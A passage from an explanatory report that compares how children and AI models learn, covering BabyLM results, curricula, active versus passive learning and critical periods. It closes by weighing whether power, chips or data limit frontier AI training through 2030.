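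Training on ten times as many words therefore reduced GPT-BERT's errors from 19 to 14 per cent. If another tenfold increase removed the same share of errors, the model would score about 90 per cent with a billion words, at least 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. Two data points are too few to rely on, but they suggest that data still limits these models, though not severely.

GPT-BERT's training text was also far from what a child hears. About 10 per cent of it was speech addressed to children. A third of the text came from the official BabyLM collection, and the rest was educational web pages and text written by another language model, which had been trained on far more than 100 million words.

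Models do much worse on the kinds of sentence that linguists consider hardest to learn from experience. To turn "The boy who is tall can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, not "is", which comes first. Children rarely hear examples that would show them that the simpler rule of moving the first verb is wrong. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 65 per cent on a test of such constructions. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

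### Images, curricula and teachers

In 2024, BabyLM models that made more passes over their training text tended to do better. Children hear each sentence once, though they may remember it, so from 2025 the organizers limited models to the equivalent of ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compared the new models with baselines, most of which used methods from earlier years. The scores below are averages over language tasks.

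| 2025 category | Best new model | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text and images | BitMar | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback from a larger model | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |

No new model trained on 100 million words beat the baseline, a version of GPT-BERT. The best new models in both text-only categories also learned by filling in hidden words. AMLM-Hard-Decay, for example, concentrated on hiding the words it was worst at predicting. Some small models matched Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on BLiMP, but all of them scored lower than Llama on tests of understanding.

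Images have added little so far. No entry beat the organizers' own image models in 2024, and the only one submitted in 2025 scored below them. The best of those baselines scored 55.8 on language tasks, while GPT-2 without images scored 55.4. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of images, because half the words in the image collection were captions, which replaced more varied text. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the supplied image representations may have limited the models' performance. One workshop paper did beat the baselines with a model that adjusted for each word how much it relied on the picture. The weak results overall don't contradict the earlier finding that images help models learn word meanings when text is scarce, since most of these tests measure other things.

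Many teams have tried a graded curriculum, in which a model is trained on simple text before difficult text. It was again the most popular approach in 2025. Teams have ranked text by sentence length, range of vocabulary and grammatical depth, but Bazin and colleagues find no consistent gain from any of these. Adjusting the order or emphasis to the model's progress had a larger effect, although this may not resemble what parents do.

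Speech addressed to children doesn't reliably help either. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, models trained on a collection with more speech did better than those trained on Wikipedia. The dialogue-trained models in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) scored at most 56 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline, but they were better at tracking which objects were in which box.

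Feedback from a larger model, meant to imitate a child's conversations with adults, produced only a small gain over the baseline in 2025. For 2026, the organizers merged the feedback and image categories into the text-only ones because both had attracted too few entries and had not produced better models, according to Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). The organizers also added a category in which English, Dutch and Chinese share the 100 million words. In early May, the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75 per cent, in the standard 100-million-word category, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In a separate Chinese competition with 18 teams, BERT-style networks again took the top two places (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

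Wilcox (2025) and other organizers conclude from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalizations about language from as much text as a human encounters, but not yet in a way that a human plausibly could. Later results fit this description well. Filling in a hidden word requires seeing the words after it, which a listener hasn't heard yet.

### What the recordings leave out

A child and a model can learn from the same number of words but use very different amounts of computation. By the organizers' training figures, a GPT-BERT baseline with 120 million parameters used about 10^18 FLOP for the 100-million-word version. Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain, 10^13 FLOP/s, gives a five-year-old about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, over 1,000 times as much. Most of that goes to seeing, moving and everything else a child does, but even 1 per cent of it would be more than ten times the model's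 total. Part of the child's advantage could therefore come from extra computation, which can make it possible to learn more from a fixed amount of text, as the previous section described. But in 2025 the models trained with more compute did not reliably score higher in the text-only categories, so a larger compute budget would help only with a method that can use it.

Video also leaves out touch and the results of the child's own actions. Vong and colleagues note that their model learned from still frames, which makes verbs hard to learn, and that it couldn't act to test a guess. A child can drop a cup to see what happens. According to Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues argue that children constantly create chances to learn by pointing, crawling and babbling. Their proposal is theoretical, and the head-camera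 studies can't test it because every model in them learned passively.

The recordings do capture some of the child's attention, because a head camera points roughly where the child looks. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a study of what infants see at mealtimes, cites evidence that 80 per cent of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. To isolate the effect of where the child looks, *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used eye-tracking data from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. The researchers cropped the same videos around the places where toddlers looked, where adults looked, or at random, and trained networks on each version. They found that the toddlers' way of looking helps a network learn about objects. Models trained on video from children's head cameras may therefore owe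 some of their success to the child's choices about where to look, which the models don't have to make.

The tests are also easier than what children do. Choosing among four pictures doesn't require a model to notice that someone is naming something, or to say the word. By 18 to 24 months, children understand about 300 words on average, while Vong and colleagues tested 22 words in familiar scenes and 64 in unfamiliar ones. For the ImageNet task, Orhan and Lake trained the final layer on over a million labelled photographs, far more labelled examples than any child gets. Grammar tests let a model compare a bad sentence with a good one, but people can reject a bad sentence without that comparison.

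Finally, evolution had shaped the chick's brain before it hatched and the child's before birth, while the networks started with random parameters. This makes the networks' successes more impressive, because if a transformer can recognize an object from new angles after seeing only what a chick saw, the task doesn't require the chick's inherited wiring. But it also makes their failures ambiguous. A model that can't form questions after reading 50 million words may fail because it lacks inborn knowledge of grammar, as the linguist Noam Chomsky would expect, or because its learning rule is poor. Bazin and colleagues therefore say the BabyLM results neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's view.

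## Does it matter how a system develops?

A network trained on recordings from a child's head camera gets some of the child's data without going through the child's development. Some researchers think this lack of development limits machines more than any shortage of data or computation. Their opponents can reply that the most capable systems learned from human text, which is unlike how any animal develops.

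### The case for bottom-up training

*Learning from the ground up*, which Efros wrote for the start of 2022, argues for bottom-up rather than top-down training. Efros counts GPT-3 as top-down because it learned from human texts. He compares a top-down system to a student who skips a semester of lectures, crams for the exam and gets an A with superficial knowledge. A bottom-up system would be trained only to predict the world around it from sensory input, not to perform human tasks. Its training would never end because the world keeps changing, but Efros hopes that a general model of the world will emerge along the way.

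The comparison implies that top-down systems should do badly outside the tasks their designers chose, yet language models handle many tasks that nobody trained them for. Pretraining is also close to what Efros recommends, since a model can learn to predict the next word without labels. He objects mostly to what these models predict, and he welcomes the field's acceptance of large models and large amounts of data.

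In *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad focuses on the order of learning. He was responding to a video of a talking robot that combined an OpenAI language model with a few skills of seeing and grasping. In his account, a two-year-old first learns to recognize a category through the senses and then attaches a name to it. Once the child has enough of these names, they can learn more from words alone. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes", but someone who knows neither only gets more words to look up. Harnad concludes that adding robotic skills to a language model can't give its words meaning. He would rather have a robot learn from the senses first and then use the language model as a tutor.

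Google DeepMind's robot model RT-2, presented in 2023, learned in the order Harnad rejects. It started as a model trained on web images and text, and its developers then trained it on robot movements. When someone asked for the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, although its robot training had not covered that request. This is evidence that words learned from the web can guide actions learned later. But RT-2 could only recombine movements from its robot data, whereas Harnad's test requires a robot to do such things with anything it can talk about.

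In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object that engineers control how AI systems learn. Engineers collect the data, choose the error to minimize and fix the order of the training stages. After release, the model's parameters don't change until the engineers train it again. A child, by contrast, chooses what to attend to, when to try something and when to watch. Dupoux and colleagues say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", which is true of their parameters but leaves out what a model can pick up from examples in its prompt. They regard such adaptation as a minor variation on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language while already living in the world.

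### Three systems and two loops

Their proposal has three parts. System A learns by observation, predicting missing parts of its input from the rest. Infants seem to learn in a similar way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces. This kind of learning works with huge amounts of data and finds abstract patterns, but it has no way to choose what to look at next and has trouble separating causes from coincidences.

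System B learns by action. It adjusts its choices to increase the expected value of

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward three steps away counts 0.73 times as much as an immediate one. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of infants who roll and crawl before they walk, without copying how adults move. System B can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts. A realistic body has 200 to 300 separate ways to move. Even if each of 200 joints could only go one way or the other, there would be about 10^60 combinations at every step.

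The two systems can help each other. System A can reduce a camera image to a short description and predict what an action would do, so that System B can plan without trying every action. System B can turn the head or pick up an object, which gives System A data it would not otherwise get.

System M controls which kind of learning happens when. The other two systems handle images and muscles, while System M receives a few summary signals, such as the size of recent prediction errors, whether somebody is looking at the learner, and how hungry or tired the body is. It uses these signals to open and close connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. If a toddler's new toy produced large prediction errors, System M might reward exploring it. If an adult then caught the child's eye and pointed to a button, System M might switch to learning by observation. During sleep,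 it would shut off the senses and muscles and replay stored episodes.

Dupoux and colleagues think evolution fixes System M's rules. That seems hard to reconcile with people learning how to study at school. The researchers reply that fixed rules could still support learning from teachers, if the rules make the learner attend to pointing, eye contact and speech.

To avoid writing these rules by hand, they propose optimization on two levels. A set of numbers φ, which acts as a genome, specifies System M and the starting states of Systems A and B. In the inner loop, Systems A and B learn over an agent's simulated lifetime. A fitness function then scores the whole lifetime, and the outer loop adjusts φ to improve the score. People would design only the fitness function and the simulated environments.

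For the outer loop, a whole life is a single data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of them. If each life took the 10^18 FLOP of a BabyLM training run, a million lives would take 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla. If each life took as much computation as a child's brain performs in five years, by Carlsmith's lowest estimate, a million lives would take 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 80 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Neither figure includes the compute needed to simulate the agents' world.

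Nobody has built the full system. Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint and say that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Evidence for their proposal has to come from experiments on separate mechanisms, and most of those experiments predate it.

### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language of about two dozen words. Sentences could contain clauses within clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to keep track of the plural "boys" across the clause in between. When Elman trained it on the full language from the start, it failed to master the task.

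Elman then staged the input, training the network first on 10,000 simple sentences. In each of four further phases, the share of complex sentences rose by 25 percentage points, until every sentence was complex. This time the network succeeded, and it also did well on sentences it had never seen.

Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also trained the network on the full language from the start, but erased its memory of earlier words after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened the interval between erasures in stages until the network kept its full memory. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up performing as well as before. The short memory seems to have acted as a filter, because the network could learn only from stretches short enough to remember.

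The psychologist Elissa Newport had made a similar proposal about people in 1990, which she called "less is more". Deaf adults who had signed from birth knew the grammar of American Sign Language better than those who started in early childhood, who in turn knew it better than those who started later. Newport suggested that young children can hold only small pieces of language in memory, so they learn the pieces and then how to combine them, while adults take in whole phrases and have more trouble breaking them into parts. But ability would also decline with starting age if a capacity specific to language faded as the brain matured, which Newport considered too.

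Elman's result did not hold up well. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, gave two groups of networks 26 passes each through sets of 10,000 sentences. One group trained throughout on the full language, in which three quarters of the sentences were complex, while the other worked up to it in stages. The staged group never did better in any of six versions of the grammar, each tested with 20 networks per group. Its disadvantage was greater when the words in a clause gave clues about the noun that the clause described, as they do in English.

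Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions that would favour staging, and found one. When every sentence was complex and the inner clauses had no connection with the outer ones, staging reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. They also tried settings similar to Elman's, with starting parameters very close to zero. Beginning with the full language still gave a lower error than staging, 0.088 compared with 0.107, but both figures were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they had reached with their own settings. Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of its settings. Rohde and Plaut add that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first even without staging.

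The 1997 experiments did not directly test a growing memory. Rohde and Plaut returned to the question in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) and again found no advantage for reduced capacity, according to *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018).

Experiments with people support staged input more strongly. In four experiments, Poletiek and colleagues taught adults artificial grammars with the same kind of nesting as "The boy the girl loves likes the dog". Those who started with simple strings learned better than those who saw strings in random order, and a group of 100 showed the same effect. Ordering by the number of nested clauses helped more than ordering by length. The evidence that a smaller memory helps people is weaker. One team found that adults who learned signs while distracted by a second task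 later used them more flexibly, but other researchers found no benefit from limited capacity. Children also usually do no better than adults at picking up hidden patterns.

Time may explain why staging helps people more than networks. An adult in a laboratory has one short session, whereas a network can go through the same sentences many times. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur found in 2021 that sorting pictures from easy to hard gave image classifiers almost no benefit on standard tests. Introducing the pictures gradually in random order worked about as well as sorting them. Starting with easy pictures did help when training was short or many labels were wrong. The BabyLM teams also found no consistent gain from ordering text by difficulty.

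Developers of large language models do order their data, though seldom from easy to hard. Many save their best text for the end of pretraining. This usually changes the mixture of data as well as its order, so a gain doesn't show that the order itself helped. The training of Meta's Llama 3 was closer to Elman's growing memory. In 2024, Meta trained the model mainly on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 128,000 in six steps. It started with shorter stretches to save computation, because comparing every token with every earlier one takes four times as much computation when the text is twice as long.

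### Acting and watching

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself to learn from what it sees. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten of each pair walked around while the other rode in a gondola that copied its movements, so both saw much the same thing. The kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid an apparent drop under glass, but the kittens that had ridden did not.

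This experiment is close to an ideal test of whether process matters, because the two kittens received nearly the same visual data. But it supports only a narrow conclusion. The kittens that had been carried behaved normally after two days of moving freely in the light, so they had probably lost little vision but hadn't learned how sight relates to their own movements. They might have recognized objects as well as the kittens that walked. The transformers that matched newborn chicks at object recognition had learned only by watching.

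Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney ran a similar experiment with machines in 2021. One program learned to play Atari video games by acting, and a second, built the same way, trained on the same experience in the same order. The second usually played much worse. An active learner that overestimates the value of a move tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate, but a passive learner never gets to test its estimates this way. Much of the gap closed when the passive program generated even a modest share of its own experience.

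Acting also lets a learner look for informative data. Deepak Pathak and colleagues built an agent in 2017 that predicts what will follow each of its actions and receives a reward when the prediction is wrong. Familiar situations stop paying, so the agent moves on. Without any reward from the game itself, it learned to cross about 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

Prediction error is a flawed reward because pure noise is always unpredictable. In a later experiment, researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change channels at random, which greatly slowed its exploration. Rewarding the agent for reducing its error avoids this problem. If its error on a puzzle drops from 0.8 to 0.6, it earns 0.2, but it earns nothing for watching a noisy screen, where its error stays at 1. Infants may do something similar. Dupoux and colleagues cite a study in which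 infants looked longest at sequences of intermediate complexity.

Curiosity has worked mainly in video games, and Dupoux and colleagues concede that its use in robots remains limited. It also hasn't made machines learn from little experience. In 2018, an OpenAI agent used a reward related to curiosity to beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that rarely gives rewards, but it needed nearly 2 billion frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about a year of continuous play.

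### Early and late experience

The same experience can have different effects at different ages. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown by 1970 that if a kitten's eye is closed for a few days in its fourth or fifth week, far fewer cells in the visual cortex respond to that eye afterwards. Closing an adult cat's eye for months had no such effect. Dupoux and colleagues compare these critical periods to the schedule engineers use to lower a network's learning rate during training.

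Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred pictures first, then on sharp ones for 160 more passes. Networks that saw only sharp pictures ended with an error rate of about 6 per cent. Those that began with roughly 140 blurred passes stayed above 18 per cent. The same number of blurred passes did more damage early in training than late. Early training on upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, so the change of pictures alone didn't cause the damage. Training only on blurred pictures doesn't push a network to develop detectors for fine detail, and these are apparently hard to add later.

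Human newborns also have blurred vision, which Dupoux and colleagues describe as a kind of natural curriculum. Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested that idea in 2018 by training networks on blurred faces before sharp ones. These networks recognized faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained in the reverse order. This is compatible with the Achille team's result, because they tested only sharp pictures, while Vogelsang's team also tested blurred ones. Early blur seems to encourage features that cover large areas of a picture. This helps when the picture is unclear, but too much blur for too long keeps the network from learning enough detail.

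Learning one thing before another doesn't by itself produce a critical period. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues trained language models on one language and then a second. Starting late did little harm to the models' learning of the second language, and they forgot the first once they stopped receiving it. Adults show nearly the opposite pattern. The models became more like people only after the researchers made the models' parameters harder to change. This fits Newport's view that maturation matters, but it leaves open whether the cause is a growing memory or a loss of flexibility.

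### What a genome can pass on

A learner's starting state is also part of its development. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe much of their early ability to inherited wiring. However, the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. If the brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and naming each connection's target takes about 37 bits, the full list would need some 600,000 times as many bits as the genome holds. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to store general rules for wiring instead, and he suggests that rules compact enough to fit may also be the ones that work in many situations.

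Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this with artificial networks in a 2024 paper. They gave each neuron in a large network a short label. A much smaller network, acting as the genome, computed the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. They trained the small network so that the large one would perform well before any learning of its own. They could compress the large network by several orders of magnitude, and it still performed nearly as well as a fully trained one. A compressed network also learned new tasks better on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

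This is good evidence that a short description can encode much of a skill, and some evidence that compression improves what the learner inherits. But the small network still had to be trained first, much as a species has to evolve. Engineers can also copy every parameter of a trained model, so its successors can start with far more detailed knowledge than a genome could hold. Compression would help engineers only where it removes details that interfere with new learning.

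### When a limit helps

Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Less is More* that shortages of energy, time, data and neural capacity promote natural intelligence, because they force the brain to find compact codes and general rules. Much of the paper is theoretical, but it also reports experiments on small models.

A reservoir is a recurrent network whose internal connections stay random, so training adjusts only the output layer. Cohen and colleagues report tests in which reservoirs and LSTMs learned from 1,000 sentences to describe scenes with between 4 and 50 kinds of object. As the number of objects grew, the reservoirs' error rose more slowly than that of an LSTM of fixed size. In another model, a simulated caregiver at first accepted vague pointing and became stricter after each success. The infant model learned faster than with a caregiver who was strict throughout.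 This supports adjusting a task to the learner, but it hardly shows that limits help, since the successful caregiver was the more lenient one.

The table separates effects on learning from savings, and includes cases from earlier sections.

| Limit | Effect on learning | What it saved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay when text is scarce | Lower error on new text | Nothing |
| Random connections in a reservoir | Error rose more slowly with vocabulary | Training computation |
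| Wiring compressed through a small "genome" | Better learning of new complex tasks | Stored information |
| Growing memory | Better in Elman's test, no advantage in later ones | Nothing |
| Short texts early in Llama 3's training | Not the reason for the limit | Training computation |
| Weaker signals in underfed mice | Coarser vision | Energy |

The first three limits probably all help by reducing how much noise a learner fits. With few examples, a flexible learner can fit the noise as well as the pattern. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten noisy points and still predict the next one badly, while a straight line may do better. With a thousand points, the same curve can fit little of the noise, and the line is too simple if the true pattern bends. The benefit of such limits should therefore shrink as the amount of data grows.

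The mouse results are a reason to be careful about what we infer from efficient brains. A brain that works well on 20 watts is adapted to its energy supply, but that doesn't mean a smaller supply would have made it more intelligent. Human evolution suggests the opposite, since our ancestors gained neurons and used more energy than other apes. Cohen and colleagues make a good case that limits shape how intelligence works, but the evidence that limits increase intelligence comes mainly from small models trained on little data.

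### The case for text and scale

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, later overtook those programs. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. General methods could also overtake a training programme modelled on infancy, because it builds in what researchers believe about how children learn.

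Sutton's bitter lesson applies only partly to Dupoux and colleagues. They designed the division into Systems A, B and M, but their outer loop would find the details by computation. Sutton doesn't defend learning from text, either. Dupoux and colleagues cite his 2025 work with David Silver for the concern that systems without interaction can't learn anything beyond what people already know.

How much a game-playing program gains from human examples depends on the task. In 2017, DeepMind trained two copies of a network to play Go, one on human games and the other by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught copy was the stronger player within a day. In StarCraft II, where a player has far more possible actions and waits much longer for the result, DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating human games and did much worse without them.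 Human data seems to help most when a beginner would almost never succeed by chance.

A language model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would almost never earn a reward. If it picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing a particular three-token answer is 1 in 10^15. After pretraining on text, it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with no training on written demonstrations of reasoning in between. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning.

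The agents that complete many hours of skilled software work in METR's tests were trained top-down, first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. No system trained mainly on raw sensory input comes close at such tasks. This is strong evidence that sensory learning doesn't have to come first for software and mathematics. It is weaker evidence that top-down training is better, because companies have put far more data, computation and engineering into it. Top-down training is also a developmental sequence, in which the system observes before it acts, and reversing that order would almost certainly fail. Dupoux and colleagues object to the rigid boundary between the stages, but nobody has yet shown at scale that a system would do better if it chose when to switch.

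### Comparing processes fairly

A fair test would give two learners the same architecture, examples and FLOP, and change only the order and pace at which they see the examples. Rohde and Plaut's work shows why researchers would also have to tune each learner's settings separately. Otherwise, a staged curriculum may win because the settings suit it. They should include a group that receives the examples gradually but in random order, as Wu and colleagues did, and continue until all the learners stop improving. A curriculum that only gets a learner to the same level sooner saves computation, which is useful but a smaller claim than raising the level it finally reaches.

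There is much better evidence that a bad developmental process can do harm than that a good one beats ordinary training. Blurred images early in training damage image classifiers, and a passive program learns less than an active one from identical experience. Most carefully designed curricula do little better than random order. A persuasive positive result would be a staged or self-directed learner that stayed ahead of an ordinarily trained one after long training, with a lead that held or grew as both became larger. If the lead shrank with size, as several effects of limits probably would, the developmental process would matter mainly for small learners.

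Active learners are also hard to compare with passive ones, because much of the benefit of activity comes from choosing better data, and giving both learners the same examples removes that benefit. Researchers would need two comparisons. To isolate the effect of acting, they could give a passive learner a copy of an active learner's experience. To measure what a self-directed learner gains overall, they could give both learners the same time and computation and let each gather its own data. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting the trials a machine needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level. Those tests would measure the overall gain if researchers also reported the computation used.

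Researchers could test Harnad's claim about order directly by giving two robots the same sensory experience, practice and text, with the text first for one and last for the other. Both robots would then have to find and use objects they knew only from descriptions. If the robot that got the text last did clearly better, and more training on the same material didn't close the gap, order would matter in the way he predicts. If they did equally well, his sequence would describe how children learn, but machines wouldn't need to follow it.

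## Which factor limits frontier AI now?

Companies that train the largest AI models buy processors, electricity, buildings and data together, and they rarely publish experiments that isolate one of them. Outsiders have to infer what is scarce from prices, waiting times and rates of growth. In autumn 2026, this evidence suggests that the main limit is installed and powered computing capacity. It is harder to say whether processors, electricity or buildings limit that capacity, because the answer varies between countries and even between sites.

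### Four ceilings for 2030

In 2024 the training compute of the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI examined whether that could continue until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. Epoch AI estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain, and calculated the largest training run each would allow. It also calculated the largest run possible given latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of training.

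| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

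The power needed for a frontier training run in 2030 can be estimated from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts including cooling and supporting equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts. If the trend continues, a run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as the Llama run, or roughly 6 GW.

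The study assumed that US data centres would grow from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW, with other uses taking 60 GW and leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company controlled a third of this and devoted 80 per cent of its share to one training run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the run would need. The study concluded that power would probably limit training first and chips second.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a result close to the data row. Under that rule, 400 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, which takes 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. The upper end of the row's range also includes images, video and repeated text.

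### The forecasts so far

Power for AI has grown much faster than the study assumed. The study forecast growth from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023 to 30 GW by 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then the world had about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, which would put the US share at around 22 GW. The forecast and this estimate may use different definitions of an AI data centre, but even if 22 GW is three times too high, the United States is still ahead of the forecast.

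The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Meta expects to open the first 1.7 GW of a new site by early 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling at that rate, it will pass 5 GW, the top of the study's range, in 2029.

Training runs are harder to check because companies disclose little about them. If training compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, it would be about 8 × 10^26 in 2026. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that the 400,000 to 500,000 chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would be enough for 4 × 10^27. Yet *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training at only around 10^26 FLOP. This is a round number, but it suggests the largest runs are well below what the hardware could support.

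Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running them all for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed would provide about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, but would leave OpenAI no compute to serve users or run experiments. Final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures. A company with more processors could therefore train better models without making its final runs larger.

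### Is electricity the bottleneck?

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take much longer than building it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. CSIS considers even high-end chips a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

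Works in Progress describes this as a shortage of grid connections rather than of energy. Grid operators have to study how each new plant or data centre would change the flow of power, and they have a long backlog. The median wait to connect a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months. Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and calls this a significant challenge. The China analyst Rui Ma reports in Fortune (2025) that people at Chinese AI hubs took the availability of energy for granted.

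Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will delay new data centres by "months — but not years". The article assumes that US AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030 and looks for ways to supply it:

| Source | Potential supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW by 2030 from two manufacturers | This is their output for all customers worldwide |
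| Solar | 200 GW over five years at the 2024 pace | Worth only about 40 GW to data centres, which also run at night |
| Using less power at peak times | 76 GW if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent | They would have to slow down during some 85 hours a year |

The third option works because utilities build grids to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Google has agreed to reduce its demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. But technology companies objected when PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few volunteered.

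The article's main argument is about cost. In the newest data centres, AI chips cost about ten times as much as power. If chips cost 10 units and power costs 1, tripling the price of power raises the total from 11 to 13, or by 18 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier expected that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. In that case, tripling the cost of power would raise the total by 57 per cent, a significant increase that buyers might still accept.

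An idle chip is expensive as well. Anthropic is leasing slightly more than 1 GW of Google's AI processors, called TPUs, for five years. The processors cost about $35 billion. If they are equally useful throughout those five years, leaving them unplugged for six months wastes $3.5 billion. Running 1 GW for six months takes 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours, so paying 30 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would add only $0.9 billion. It can therefore make sense to rent expensive generators while waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with turbines in Memphis, and brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The turbines also polluted the air nearby, where Ostrovsky describes a spike in nitrogen dioxide.

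Epoch AI also points out that US electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have hardly changed in twenty years. This is good evidence that supply stagnated because demand did, but weaker evidence about whether power is scarce now, because electricity can be cheap and still scarce if new sites must wait seven years for a connection. Prices have also begun to rise. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity cost 76 per cent more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres, though some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts.

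If electricity were as scarce as CSIS claims, chips waiting for power should be accumulating. The cloud company CoreWeave instead reported that the time it needed to install new hardware fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. With a lag of two quarters, the estimate would be 12 million. Both estimates rely on assumed lags rather than counts of the chips that the largest cloud companies have in storage, so CSIS could still be right about some of those companies.

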